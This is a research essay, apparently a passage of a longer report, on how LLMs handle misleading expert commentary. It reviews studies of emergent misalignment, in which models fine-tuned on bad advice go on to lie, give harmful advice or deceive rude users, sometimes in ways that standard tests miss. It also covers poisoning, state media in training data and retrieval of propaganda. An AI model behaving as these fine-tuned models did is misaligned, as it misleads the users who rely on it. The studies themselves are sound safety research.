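Some newer models calculate very well how far to rely on an imperfect partner when they are told how often the partner fails, what checking costs and what a mistake costs. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios that gave this information. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice 99% of the time. Most of the others checked too often. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, checked in 29 of 32 scenarios where a check cost more than it was worth.

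These scenarios were mainly about partners' reliability rather than their motives, and readers of expert commentary seldom have such figures. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score suggests that weak arithmetic isn't why the strongest models trust the wrong people. They may go wrong earlier, when they estimate how likely it is that someone wants to mislead them.

### Models seldom suspect malice

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares the motives that people and models suggest for the same behaviour. It uses an earlier study in which 201 people read about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In different versions, the employee keeps quiet, reports it internally, tells the regulator or tells a newspaper. The participants explained in their own words why the employee acted that way.

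Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, complete a sentence about the same employee's motive 100 times for each version. They then used another model to classify all the answers. The table gives the share that mentioned a hostile motive, such as wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues:

| What the employee does | People | Gemma | Gemma, told of a grudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
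| Keeps quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 69% |
| Reports it internally | 11.8% | 0% | 61% |
| Tells the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 55% |
| Tells a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 93% |

The last column shows the results when Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge against the colleagues. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about moving an armchair, the share stayed between 0% and 7%. So the model could easily attribute malice, but it almost never did without a reason in the text.

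When the employee kept quiet, all of Gemma's answers cited self-interest, compared with 81% of people's. When the employee went to the regulator or a newspaper, only 4% or 5% of Gemma's answers did, compared with 26% and 29% of people's. Self-interest is probably a more common motive for misleading commentary than a wish to harm the reader, since an analyst who inflates a rating usually wants to win business for the bank.

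Wu and Shi also examined whether the model was hiding its suspicions, using a similar story about a doctor who reports a colleague for false billing. The model rated how far various motives explained the doctor's behaviour, and probes measured how strongly its internal activity represented each motive. When the doctor reported the colleague within the clinic or to the authorities, the ratings for hostility and self-interest were generally no lower than the probe readings, so the model apparently wasn't hiding a suspicion.

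Another sentence described the two doctors as rivals for a position. This raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50, on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive outright, but raised the internal reading by only 0.03. A grudge raised both measures of hostility by similar amounts, 0.24 internally and 0.20 in the ratings.

The rivalry result matters because competition is the main reason to mislead a rival. A model might describe a competitor's motive as selfish even though its internal representation of that motive is not much stronger, and perhaps it would not read the competitor's claims any differently. But Wu and Shi did not test whether the model believed the doctor less. Their measurement of the internal representation was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.32, so a moderate change is possible.

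These models are much more recent than those in Wu and colleagues' study. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated the doctor who reported fraud as less hostile and less self-interested than people did. Researchers outside Anthropic can't run the same internal tests on them.

We can't conclude that the models were wrong, because the characters are fictional and have no true motives. People may be too cynical, rather than the models too kind. Reporting fraud is also admirable, and models might be more suspicious of a fund manager who praises a share.

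### When nobody states the motive

The rational listener's formula still works when the speaker's motive is unknown, but its answer depends heavily on how common the listener thinks hidden motives are. In the credit card example, suppose the listener doesn't know whether the speaker gets no bonus or one worth 3. If 40% of speakers get the bonus, a recommended card has a 67% chance of being good. A listener who thinks only 1% of speakers get it would estimate that chance at 87%.

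Gemma's answers suggest that a model's starting assumption might be closer to the trusting listener's. The model would then be most vulnerable to authors who disclose least, because they don't give it the reason for caution that a bank does when it prints its conflict of interest.

Users can sometimes tell the model about the motive themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about Merrill's Homestore report could mention the bank's conflict of interest. Users who don't know the motive can ask the model who would gain if readers believed the report. Wu and colleagues' reminder about incentives suggests this could help a little, although they tested it on advertisements and older models.

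Telling a model about a motive can also make it too suspicious. In Wu and Shi's experiment, the text mentioned the employee's grudge without stating that the employee had acted on it, yet most of Gemma's answers then named a hostile motive. A company could exploit this by publicising a critic's financial interest. Critics with such an interest can still be right, as Andrew Left was in many of his early warnings.

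## Does training on misleading advice make a model misleading?

Training on misleading advice can make a model misleading if bad advice makes up much of the data in a round of fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that misleading commentary scattered through a pretraining corpus has the same effect. A model trained on slanted share tips might start slanting its own advice on medicine or travel, even if it did not learn the tips' false claims as facts.

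Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful output changes how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

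### Risky financial advice

Edward Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect with bad advice instead of code. In 2025 they released training sets of risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, all written by language models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a financial set of this kind, with 6,000 questions. Its answers suggest, for example, investing emergency funds in volatile assets or borrowing to speculate.

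Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the trained model a few open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and having another model grade the answers. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team found a model with only 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

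These scores mostly measure open malice. When a user said they needed money, one of OpenAI's models that had been trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, which is unlikely to fool anyone. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also became less honest, which is more relevant here. Its honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

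Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, built a control for the financial data by having GPT-4o answer the same questions safely. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the two sets alternately. Misaligned answers rose sharply when the model trained on risky advice, and about 40 safe examples removed most of them. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the safe training no longer seemed to protect the model against a second round of risky advice. Training on risky advice did make the model misaligned in this setting, but details unrelated to honesty, such as answer length, can change the size of the effect.

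### Learning a kind of author

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested training on advice in eight subjects, including personal finance, law and health. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer, but not when trained on the correct ones. The subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than the obvious ones, perhaps partly because training on obvious errors made the model give more absurd answers, which the graders counted as incoherent.

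To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that respond to different kinds of text. They searched 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after the bad training, then turned the most likely causes up or down. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

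Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of author during pretraining, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the kinds more likely to give that advice. Since those authors would also say other harmful things, the change spreads to other subjects. On this account, a model trained on slanted analysis might learn what sort of person writes it as well as what it claims.

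Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. That feature is relevant to half-truths because it responds to stories that play down something important. Models trained on the subtle errors were also less likely to recommend anything illegal. A model that had learned from skilful commentators might therefore seem much less villainous than the famous examples, and standard tests could miss it.

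Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a trained model behaved worst on questions that the original model represented in a similar way to the training data. The average correlation between distance from that data and harmfulness was −0.73. Models that they had simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. If they are right, a model trained on misleading share tips would be most likely to mislead people who ask related questions, which would harm a bank's clients even without a broader change in the model's character.

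Harmless data can cause the effect too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model somehow perceives malice in these answers. Alternatively, any training that is odd enough may weaken a model's usual character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different data and models, so the question remains open.

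### Experts in stories

In these experiments the assistant gave the bad answers, but human experts write the commentary. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a model can pick up habits from human characters. In each of its 6,000 training stories, a knowledgeable person helped someone with an everyday problem. In 100 of them, the person seeking help became insulting, and the helper switched to subtly harmful advice while staying friendly.

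After fine-tuning on these stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, compared with 0.9% after training on benign stories alone. It never did so when users stayed polite. The bad stories made up only 1.7% of the data. The test covered medicine, finance and other problems that the stories did not include.

The model had learned when to mislead as well as how. An analyst who is candid except when their bank wants a company's business follows a similar rule, but nobody has tested whether models learn it. The model also copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and characters from elite universities more than those from other ones. Many financial and foreign policy experts would fit both descriptions, so their habits might carry over more easily than an internet troll's. But each story showed the insult that set off the bad advice, while a broker's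 report doesn't normally show the banking deal behind it.

### What happens when the purpose is stated

A stated reason for the bad output can largely prevent the effect. In the original experiment, GPT-4o stayed aligned on the standard questions if the users in its training data had asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

Tan and colleagues turned this into a method. They put a short instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", before every training example and removed it when testing the model. The model still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. They argue that the instruction makes the bad output less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The instruction has to describe the problem, since a similar one that didn't mention flawed code didn't help.

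By the same logic, a label such as "the author's bank is seeking this company's business" might stop a model from treating slanted praise as normal advice. Nobody seems to have tried this with real reports.

The protection is also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version still gave misaligned answers when a question contained cues from the training prompts. A model trained with labelled reports might similarly behave well in general conversation but badly when a prompt looks like a broker's note.

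### Smaller doses

Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect answers in a training set of 6,000. Models began giving misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code this happened only when 75% was incorrect. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the training answers were incorrect, before the models' own answers changed. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

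Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, report that one small model's honesty score fell by a quarter when 1% of an otherwise ordinary fine-tuning set was bad medical data. But another model's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad data. It was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The 1% result is therefore weak evidence of a general threshold.

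Diluting bad training data can hide the misalignment it causes instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers like code.

Step-by-step reasoning can also hide the effects of training on misleading advice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as that share rose.

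Some bad examples do more damage than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on 5% of the set (roughly 295 examples) had about the same effect, though the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% they chose. A standard harmfulness filter only partly identified the most influential examples. Data that passes a safety filter can still cause misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models on bad medical, legal and security advice that left out any answers safety classifiers had flagged as dangerous. Between 17% and 35% of the answers to the test questions were misaligned, depending on the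 model and subject.

### Does this carry over to real commentary?

Paulo and colleagues' 295 examples included no good advice, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes misleading reports with sincere ones, novels, recipes and other text. If the effect depends on the share of bad text rather than the amount, the share of misleading commentary in real training data is probably far below the levels that had an effect in most of these experiments.

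Skilfully misleading commentary might also corrupt a model less. A model that already knows emergency savings don't belong in volatile assets can recognise advice to put them there as bad, and so can learn something about its author. But if an analyst's false claim is plausible and the model has no reason to doubt it, the model may simply learn the claim as true. Even hindsight would not always show that the advice was bad. Blodget's "buy" rating on GoTo, for example, was insincere but profitable.

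The effect also depends on the form of the text. It fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues switched training data between advice and computer code without changing the content. Published analysis is in neither form, since it rarely answers a user's question directly.

Vetter and colleagues tested human writing more directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many about villains, manipulation and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When a model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. These documents were not expert analysis, and the incoherence makes the low rate from the original format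 hard to interpret, but the result is a reason to doubt that ordinary articles affect a model the way the artificial advice does.

The best evidence from pretraining concerns text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). When about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AI systems misbehaving, the model chose the harmful option in 51% of test scenarios like those in the documents, up from 45% without them. In other scenarios the rate stayed at 40%. After the usual training to be a helpful assistant, the model that had seen the documents behaved slightly better than the one that hadn't.

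So 1% of openly bad examples had a small effect that didn't spread or last. Misleading commentary probably has an even weaker effect on an assistant's behaviour, because it describes human experts rather than AI systems. It might matter more when combined with later training. In a small artificial test, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the effects of bad fine-tuning on a hard task spread further when the model had seen more of the bad behaviour in pretraining. The amount seen in pretraining made little difference for an easy task.

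A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own research archive has more reason to worry than the developer of a general chatbot, because slanted notes could make up a large share of the training data. Stopping training early may help, because the models that became misaligned in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) had learned, on average, 93% of the intended task before the misalignment appeared.

### An experiment that could settle it

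Vetter and colleagues say the direct test of their own documents would be to add or remove them during pretraining, which they couldn't afford. To test expert commentary, researchers could train three models on the same corpus, adding a different set of reports for two of them. The first would get reports that their writers privately contradicted, like Blodget's. The second would get sincere reports matched for subject, rating, length and tone, and the third would get neither set. After identical assistant training, all three would advise users on unrelated matters where the model's operator would gain if the user chose badly.

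If the first model misled users more than the second, it would have learned from traces of the writers' insincerity in the commentary. If the first two were equally misleading and the third less so, the promotional style would be the more likely cause. The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with different amounts of commentary, and test the models with reasoning on and off and with prompts that resemble research notes.

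Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, which is expensive, but a large developer could easily afford it. Finding enough reports would be harder. One percent of their pretraining text was 5 billion tokens, equivalent to a million reports of 5,000 tokens each, and regulators have exposed far fewer than that. Researchers could have a model write imitations, but Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that machine-written text may be part of the cause. It would cost less to start by fine-tuning small models on the real reports and on imitations to see whether the two have the same effect.

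## What distortions have been measured in models people use?

Studies of commercial models have found that a US model was too optimistic about Chinese companies, that several models favoured large technology shares, and that models gave more favourable answers about governments when asked in the languages of countries with little press freedom. Chatbots have also repeated false stories from Russian websites, though researchers disagree about how often and why. None of these studies isolates the effect of text written to mislead rivals. The optimism about Chinese companies is the best explained of these distortions so far, and it seems to come from news the model lacked rather than from misleading text.

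### Two models, the same Chinese companies

In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to predict the share price and earnings per share of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The predictions were for December 31, 2024, five or six months after the models' training data ended. Each model also wrote a short description of every company, and the researchers scored how positive the wording was.

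ChatGPT's answers were more optimistic on all three measures. Its price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, or 12.5% of the average actual share price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan higher, or 68% of average actual earnings. Its descriptions were also more positive, by about a fifth of the average score.

ChatGPT was also less accurate than DeepSeek. Its average error was 12.3% larger for prices and 67.8% larger for earnings. These figures imply that DeepSeek's price forecasts were poor too, off by almost 9 yuan on average when the average share cost about 19. Optimism explains only part of ChatGPT's larger error on earnings. Raising every forecast by 0.40 yuan can add at most 0.40 yuan to the average error, but ChatGPT's average error was 1.81 yuan larger than DeepSeek's. The rest presumably comes from large errors on particular companies.

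Cao and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had seen too little Chinese news. Between June 2022 and June 2024, the average company in their sample appeared in about 27 articles in a database of Chinese financial media, but in fewer than two in a database of US financial news. In the Chinese coverage, each company had on average 2.2 more negative articles than positive ones, while the US coverage was very slightly positive. A model that learned mainly from US sources would therefore have missed more bad news than good.

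To test this, they put summaries of each company's Chinese news into the prompt. ChatGPT's forecasts fell while DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the gap between the models was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero on any of the three measures. Letting both models search the web instead cut the price gap by 78% but did not close it, perhaps because search results are less relevant than selected articles.

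The models did not differ significantly on 5,844 US companies, which were probably well covered in both models' training data. They also gave similar answers about 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so a Chinese name alone did not make ChatGPT's answers optimistic. For real Chinese companies also listed in the United States, the gap between the models was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings.

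The direction of ChatGPT's bias depended on which news appeared mainly in Chinese outlets. Its price forecast was an estimated 3 yuan above DeepSeek's when nearly all the bad news about a company was in those outlets, and about 0.7 yuan below when nearly all the good news was. An investor therefore can't fix ChatGPT's forecasts by always subtracting a few yuan, because the right correction depends on what the training sources left out, which the investor usually doesn't know.

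The cause is probably training, because both models received the same prompts and no documents. Cao and colleagues also argue that the Chinese news was entirely missing from ChatGPT's training data. They reason that if the news had been included but given too little weight, what the model had already learned would have reduced the effect of the summaries. This is less certain, because the summaries might have had just as much effect on a model that had learned only a little from the news.

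Either way, the study shows the effect of missing text, not of deception. Someone who saw only that ChatGPT overrated these companies could easily blame flattering analysts, and would probably be wrong.

Researchers could look for the effect of flattering analyst research on a model by comparing two equal groups of companies with equally thorough news coverage. Banks that sold the companies' shares would have written most of the research on the first group, and other banks would have written most of the research on the second. If the model rated the first group more highly but those companies did no better, slanted research would be a plausible cause. Analysts' sincere enthusiasm would be another, so the researchers would also need to match the companies on analysts' published earnings forecasts, which conflicted analysts have less reason to inflate.

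### Preferences that resist contrary evidence

Some models favour certain stocks even when the arguments they are given are evenly balanced. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 index of large US companies for five years. A seventh model wrote equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each stock, all predicting a 5% price move. Each of the six models then chose "buy" or "sell" ten times per stock. The score was the proportion of "buy" answers minus the proportion of "sell" answers, so eight buys and two sells would score 0.6.

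Llama 4 Scout's scores were at least 0.74 in every sector of the economy, while GPT-4.1's ranged from −0.23 to 0.13. Technology scored highest in five of the six models. All six gave the largest quarter of companies higher scores than the smallest quarter.

Lee and colleagues then gave the models more evidence against their preferences. The models almost always changed their answer when every argument opposed the preference, but did so much less often when even a few arguments supported it, although the opposing arguments were always in the majority. In a related test, the two sides had equal numbers of arguments, but the opposing ones predicted a 15% move instead of 5%. Most models still changed their answer less than 60% of the time.

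These results probably make the preferences look stronger than they are. A model that leans slightly towards a share could break every tie in its favour and score close to 1. A model can also reasonably keep a well-founded opinion when three short arguments oppose it and two support it. Lee and colleagues suggest that models favour big technology companies because people write about them so much, but the researchers did not test this. The companies' years of strong profits are another possible explanation. The researchers also warn that the test may not work on reasoning models, which can detect that the evidence is lopsided.

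The preferences still matter when someone asks a model to weigh a flattering report on a company against a critical one. If the model already favours the company, it may rate the flattering report higher for reasons unrelated to its quality.

A model's preferences can also depend on the form of the evidence. Lee and colleagues' models tended to favor arguments for betting against recent price trends. But *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, when given 12 weeks of past returns, ranked shares as if trends would continue. This made its rankings worse than random, because returns in the data tended to reverse. Prompts asking the model to avoid this mistake reduced it by only about 30% at best. The data did not name the companies, so commentary about particular companies can't explain the result.

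The preferences in both studies must come mostly from training, since the prompts were balanced or anonymous. Neither study can show which training text was responsible, or whether the preference came from pretraining or later training. A developer could test whether brokers' research contributes by training a model with and without it, keeping everything else the same, and then repeating Lee and colleagues' test on both versions.

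### State media in training data

State-controlled news resembles misleading commentary more than missing news does, because officials choose its wording to influence readers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such news from China into training data and then into models' answers.

Researchers compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. They found long stretches of matching text in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

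Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread elsewhere on the internet, so labelling each document with its web address would usually not have shown a model where the wording came from. Commercial models had evidently been trained on some of this wording, because they completed between 3% and 10% of the distinctive phrases when given the first ten words.

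Waight and colleagues then ran an experiment on Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news matched by topic and date, or on random Chinese web pages. Almost 80% of the time, the copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two sets of documents pushed the model in the same direction, but less strongly. The researchers also asked the original model and copies trained on ten times as many documents whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on web pages said it was, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

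The comparison between scripted and unscripted news resembles the one researchers need for expert commentary, because the two sets cover similar events but were written differently. But the state controlled both sets, and much of this news is meant for China's citizens rather than for rivals. Scripted articles also repeat the same phrases, and false claims that agree with one another are harder for a model to reject. The extra effect could come from this repetition rather than from an intent to mislead. A third set of sincere articles, as repetitive as the scripted ones, would help separate these causes.

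Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine people compare them without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer originally given in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for other questions. When an AI judge made the comparison, the rate for questions about China was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

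The pattern extends beyond China. Another test covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues repeated this test and the Chinese one on newer models, with similar results.

For Llama 2, training was certainly the cause, because the researchers changed nothing else. It is also the likely cause in the commercial models, but their developers don't publish the training data, and sincere patriotism or self-censorship among ordinary writers could produce the same pattern. A more favourable answer may also be no less accurate. To isolate the effect of an intent to mislead rivals, researchers could use subjects on which a government told foreigners one thing and its own officials another, as with the Soviet pledge on nuclear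 weapons. They could train one copy of a model on each version and compare the copies' predictions of what the government did.

### When a model retrieves state media

State media can also change a model's answers without any training. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four models 720 questions about who owned 251 disputed territories. Sometimes they first gave the model state media articles from the country whose language the question used. For example, a question in Russian about Crimea would come with Russian articles, which tend to describe the peninsula as having rejoined Russia, while Ukrainian ones describe an annexation.

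The models' answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the models had retrieved. The shift was largest with English-language articles, which governments publish mainly for foreigners. Retrieval caused the shift, since each model's parameters stayed the same.

Mixing articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent across languages but did not increase their agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. Across 16 combinations of model and source, reading state media lowered that agreement in eight, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for sovereignty, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

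Researchers could test whether the author's motive mattered by replacing each state article with an independent one of the same length that made the same claim. If the models' answers shifted as much, the shift came from the claim rather than from anything specific to propaganda.

Li and colleagues also found that state media makes up less than 1% of pages in English web data, but 17.8% in Uyghur. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Those figures are based on applying the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The latest jump came mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that copy web pages. A training corpus can therefore become more slanted even if no government publishes anything new.

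### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of almost 200 websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin stories. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought it to wide attention in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that it targeted AI models rather than human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

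NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, including an innocent question and a prompt written as if by someone with bad intentions. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied to NewsGuard in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They then asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Only 5% of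 the 416 responses supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot's search finds mostly unreliable ones. They found little evidence that the network had successfully "groomed" the models by flooding the web.

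The 34% and 5% figures can't be compared directly, because the teams used different questions, chatbots and scoring rules. Alyukov and colleagues' 416 responses also come from only 13 questions, so replacing a few of them could have changed the result. Sadeghi told DW, the German broadcaster, that even innocent questions had produced false answers in NewsGuard's tests. DW also described another experiment in which chatbots confirmed fake news in just over a quarter of 2,100 responses.

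The two explanations are also compatible, as an article in Riddle, an online journal about Russia, points out. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a Pravda page, but not why someone put the page there. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

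Data voids matter more for expert commentary than for famous political lies, because an analyst who covers a small company, or a security firm that describes a new piece of malware, may be the only source on the subject. A chatbot that searched for other sources might find only copies of the original commentary.

Even when the chatbots resisted a false claim, they described its source poorly. Of the 30 responses that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

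The citations suggest that retrieval caused many of these problems, but Pravda's articles also appear to have reached training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found citations to the network in Wikipedia articles, which developers commonly use to train models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on. A major open model could reproduce some of the propaganda in the archive almost word for word.

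A model can reproduce an article without representing its claims as true, though. DFRLab also warns that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model's answers. That figure comes from an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which a trigger phrase made models output gibberish, whereas false claims about Ukraine compete with a great deal of other text.

Fact-checking may fill some data voids. A November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described trying two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. One involved the claim that Ukrainian fighters burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and the other the claim that President Zelensky banned Trump's social network. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. This is only an anecdote, but it matches what the data-void explanation predicts once reliable sources have covered a story.

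A better test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions with search off, with search on, and with search on but Pravda's pages removed from the results. False answers with search off would suggest that the chatbot learned the claims in training. If it stopped giving false answers once the pages were removed, that would suggest it had been repeating what it found in the search results. Researchers could then replace each Pravda page with an honest but mistaken article. If the chatbot repeated false claims from both sources equally often, it would be as vulnerable to ordinary errors on obscure subjects as to propaganda.

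### What threat reports could reveal

Reports on cyberattacks could make a clearer test than disputed territories, because technical evidence sometimes proves an attribution wrong. Early reports blamed North Korea for the Olympic Destroyer attack, for example, but were later corrected. A current model has probably been trained on the correction. Asking it who carried out the attack, with search turned off, would show whether training had replaced the early answer with the right one, but not how the model handles a false attribution that nobody has corrected yet.

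Researchers could invent an attack and write several reports that all attribute it to the wrong group because of one forged clue. In a second version, the reports would rely on separate clues. A careful reader should be far more confident in the attribution in the second version, whereas a model that merely counts reports would be equally confident in both. The researchers could then add an analysis that exposes the forgery and see how far the model changes its answer. If real experts still disagreed about an attack, a good answer would describe the disagreement instead of naming a culprit.

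This would test how models handle analysts who were deceived but wrote honestly. To study analysts who mislead, researchers would need reports whose writers privately blamed someone other than the party they named, paired with sincere reports that reached the same wrong conclusion.

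## How can misleading commentary be detected?

Investigators usually catch a misleading expert by comparing what the expert published with what the expert did or said elsewhere. Model developers seldom have that evidence, so an automatic detector must rely mostly on the text, which is the weakest evidence of what the author believed. Most commentary is probably honest, so even a good detector is likely to flag more honest commentary than misleading commentary.

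| Evidence | What a mismatch can show | Innocent explanations | Can a developer get the data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words against actions | The author didn't act on the published view | A need for cash, a change of mind | Partly, from public filings |
| Words to one audience against words to another | The author gave someone else a different view | A change of mind, flattery of the other audience | Mostly from court records and leaks |
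| Claims against later outcomes | The claim was wrong | Honest error, bad luck | Often for companies, less often for cyberattacks and wars |
| The language itself | The text resembles text that researchers labelled deceptive | The subject, the industry, the author's style | Yes |

### Actions and private remarks

The case against Andrew Left relied on trades that readers of his tweets could not see. Developers can use some public evidence instead. For example, large American fund managers must report many of their shareholdings every quarter, but a bet opened and closed on the same day may never appear in those filings. In geopolitics, satellite images can show an army moving towards a border while its government denies planning an attack, but not whether the government is preparing to attack or bluffing.

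Private remarks can be stronger evidence than actions because they may state what the author thought, as Blodget's emails did. But an analyst might criticise a company in private to please a client who is betting against it, or might honestly change their mind between an email and a report. Developers can get private remarks mainly from lawsuits and leaks, which cover few authors.

Comparing two published messages meant for different readers is easier, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar did with ratings and earnings forecasts. *Analysts’ Legal Records, Opportunism, and Career Consequences* repeats their comparison on 163,057 pairs of ratings and forecasts, each pair issued by one analyst for one company on the same day. A developer could buy such data, but a single mismatch may reflect ordinary enthusiasm rather than an intent to mislead. A developer could also compare what a state news outlet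 publishes at home with what it publishes in English.

### What happened afterwards

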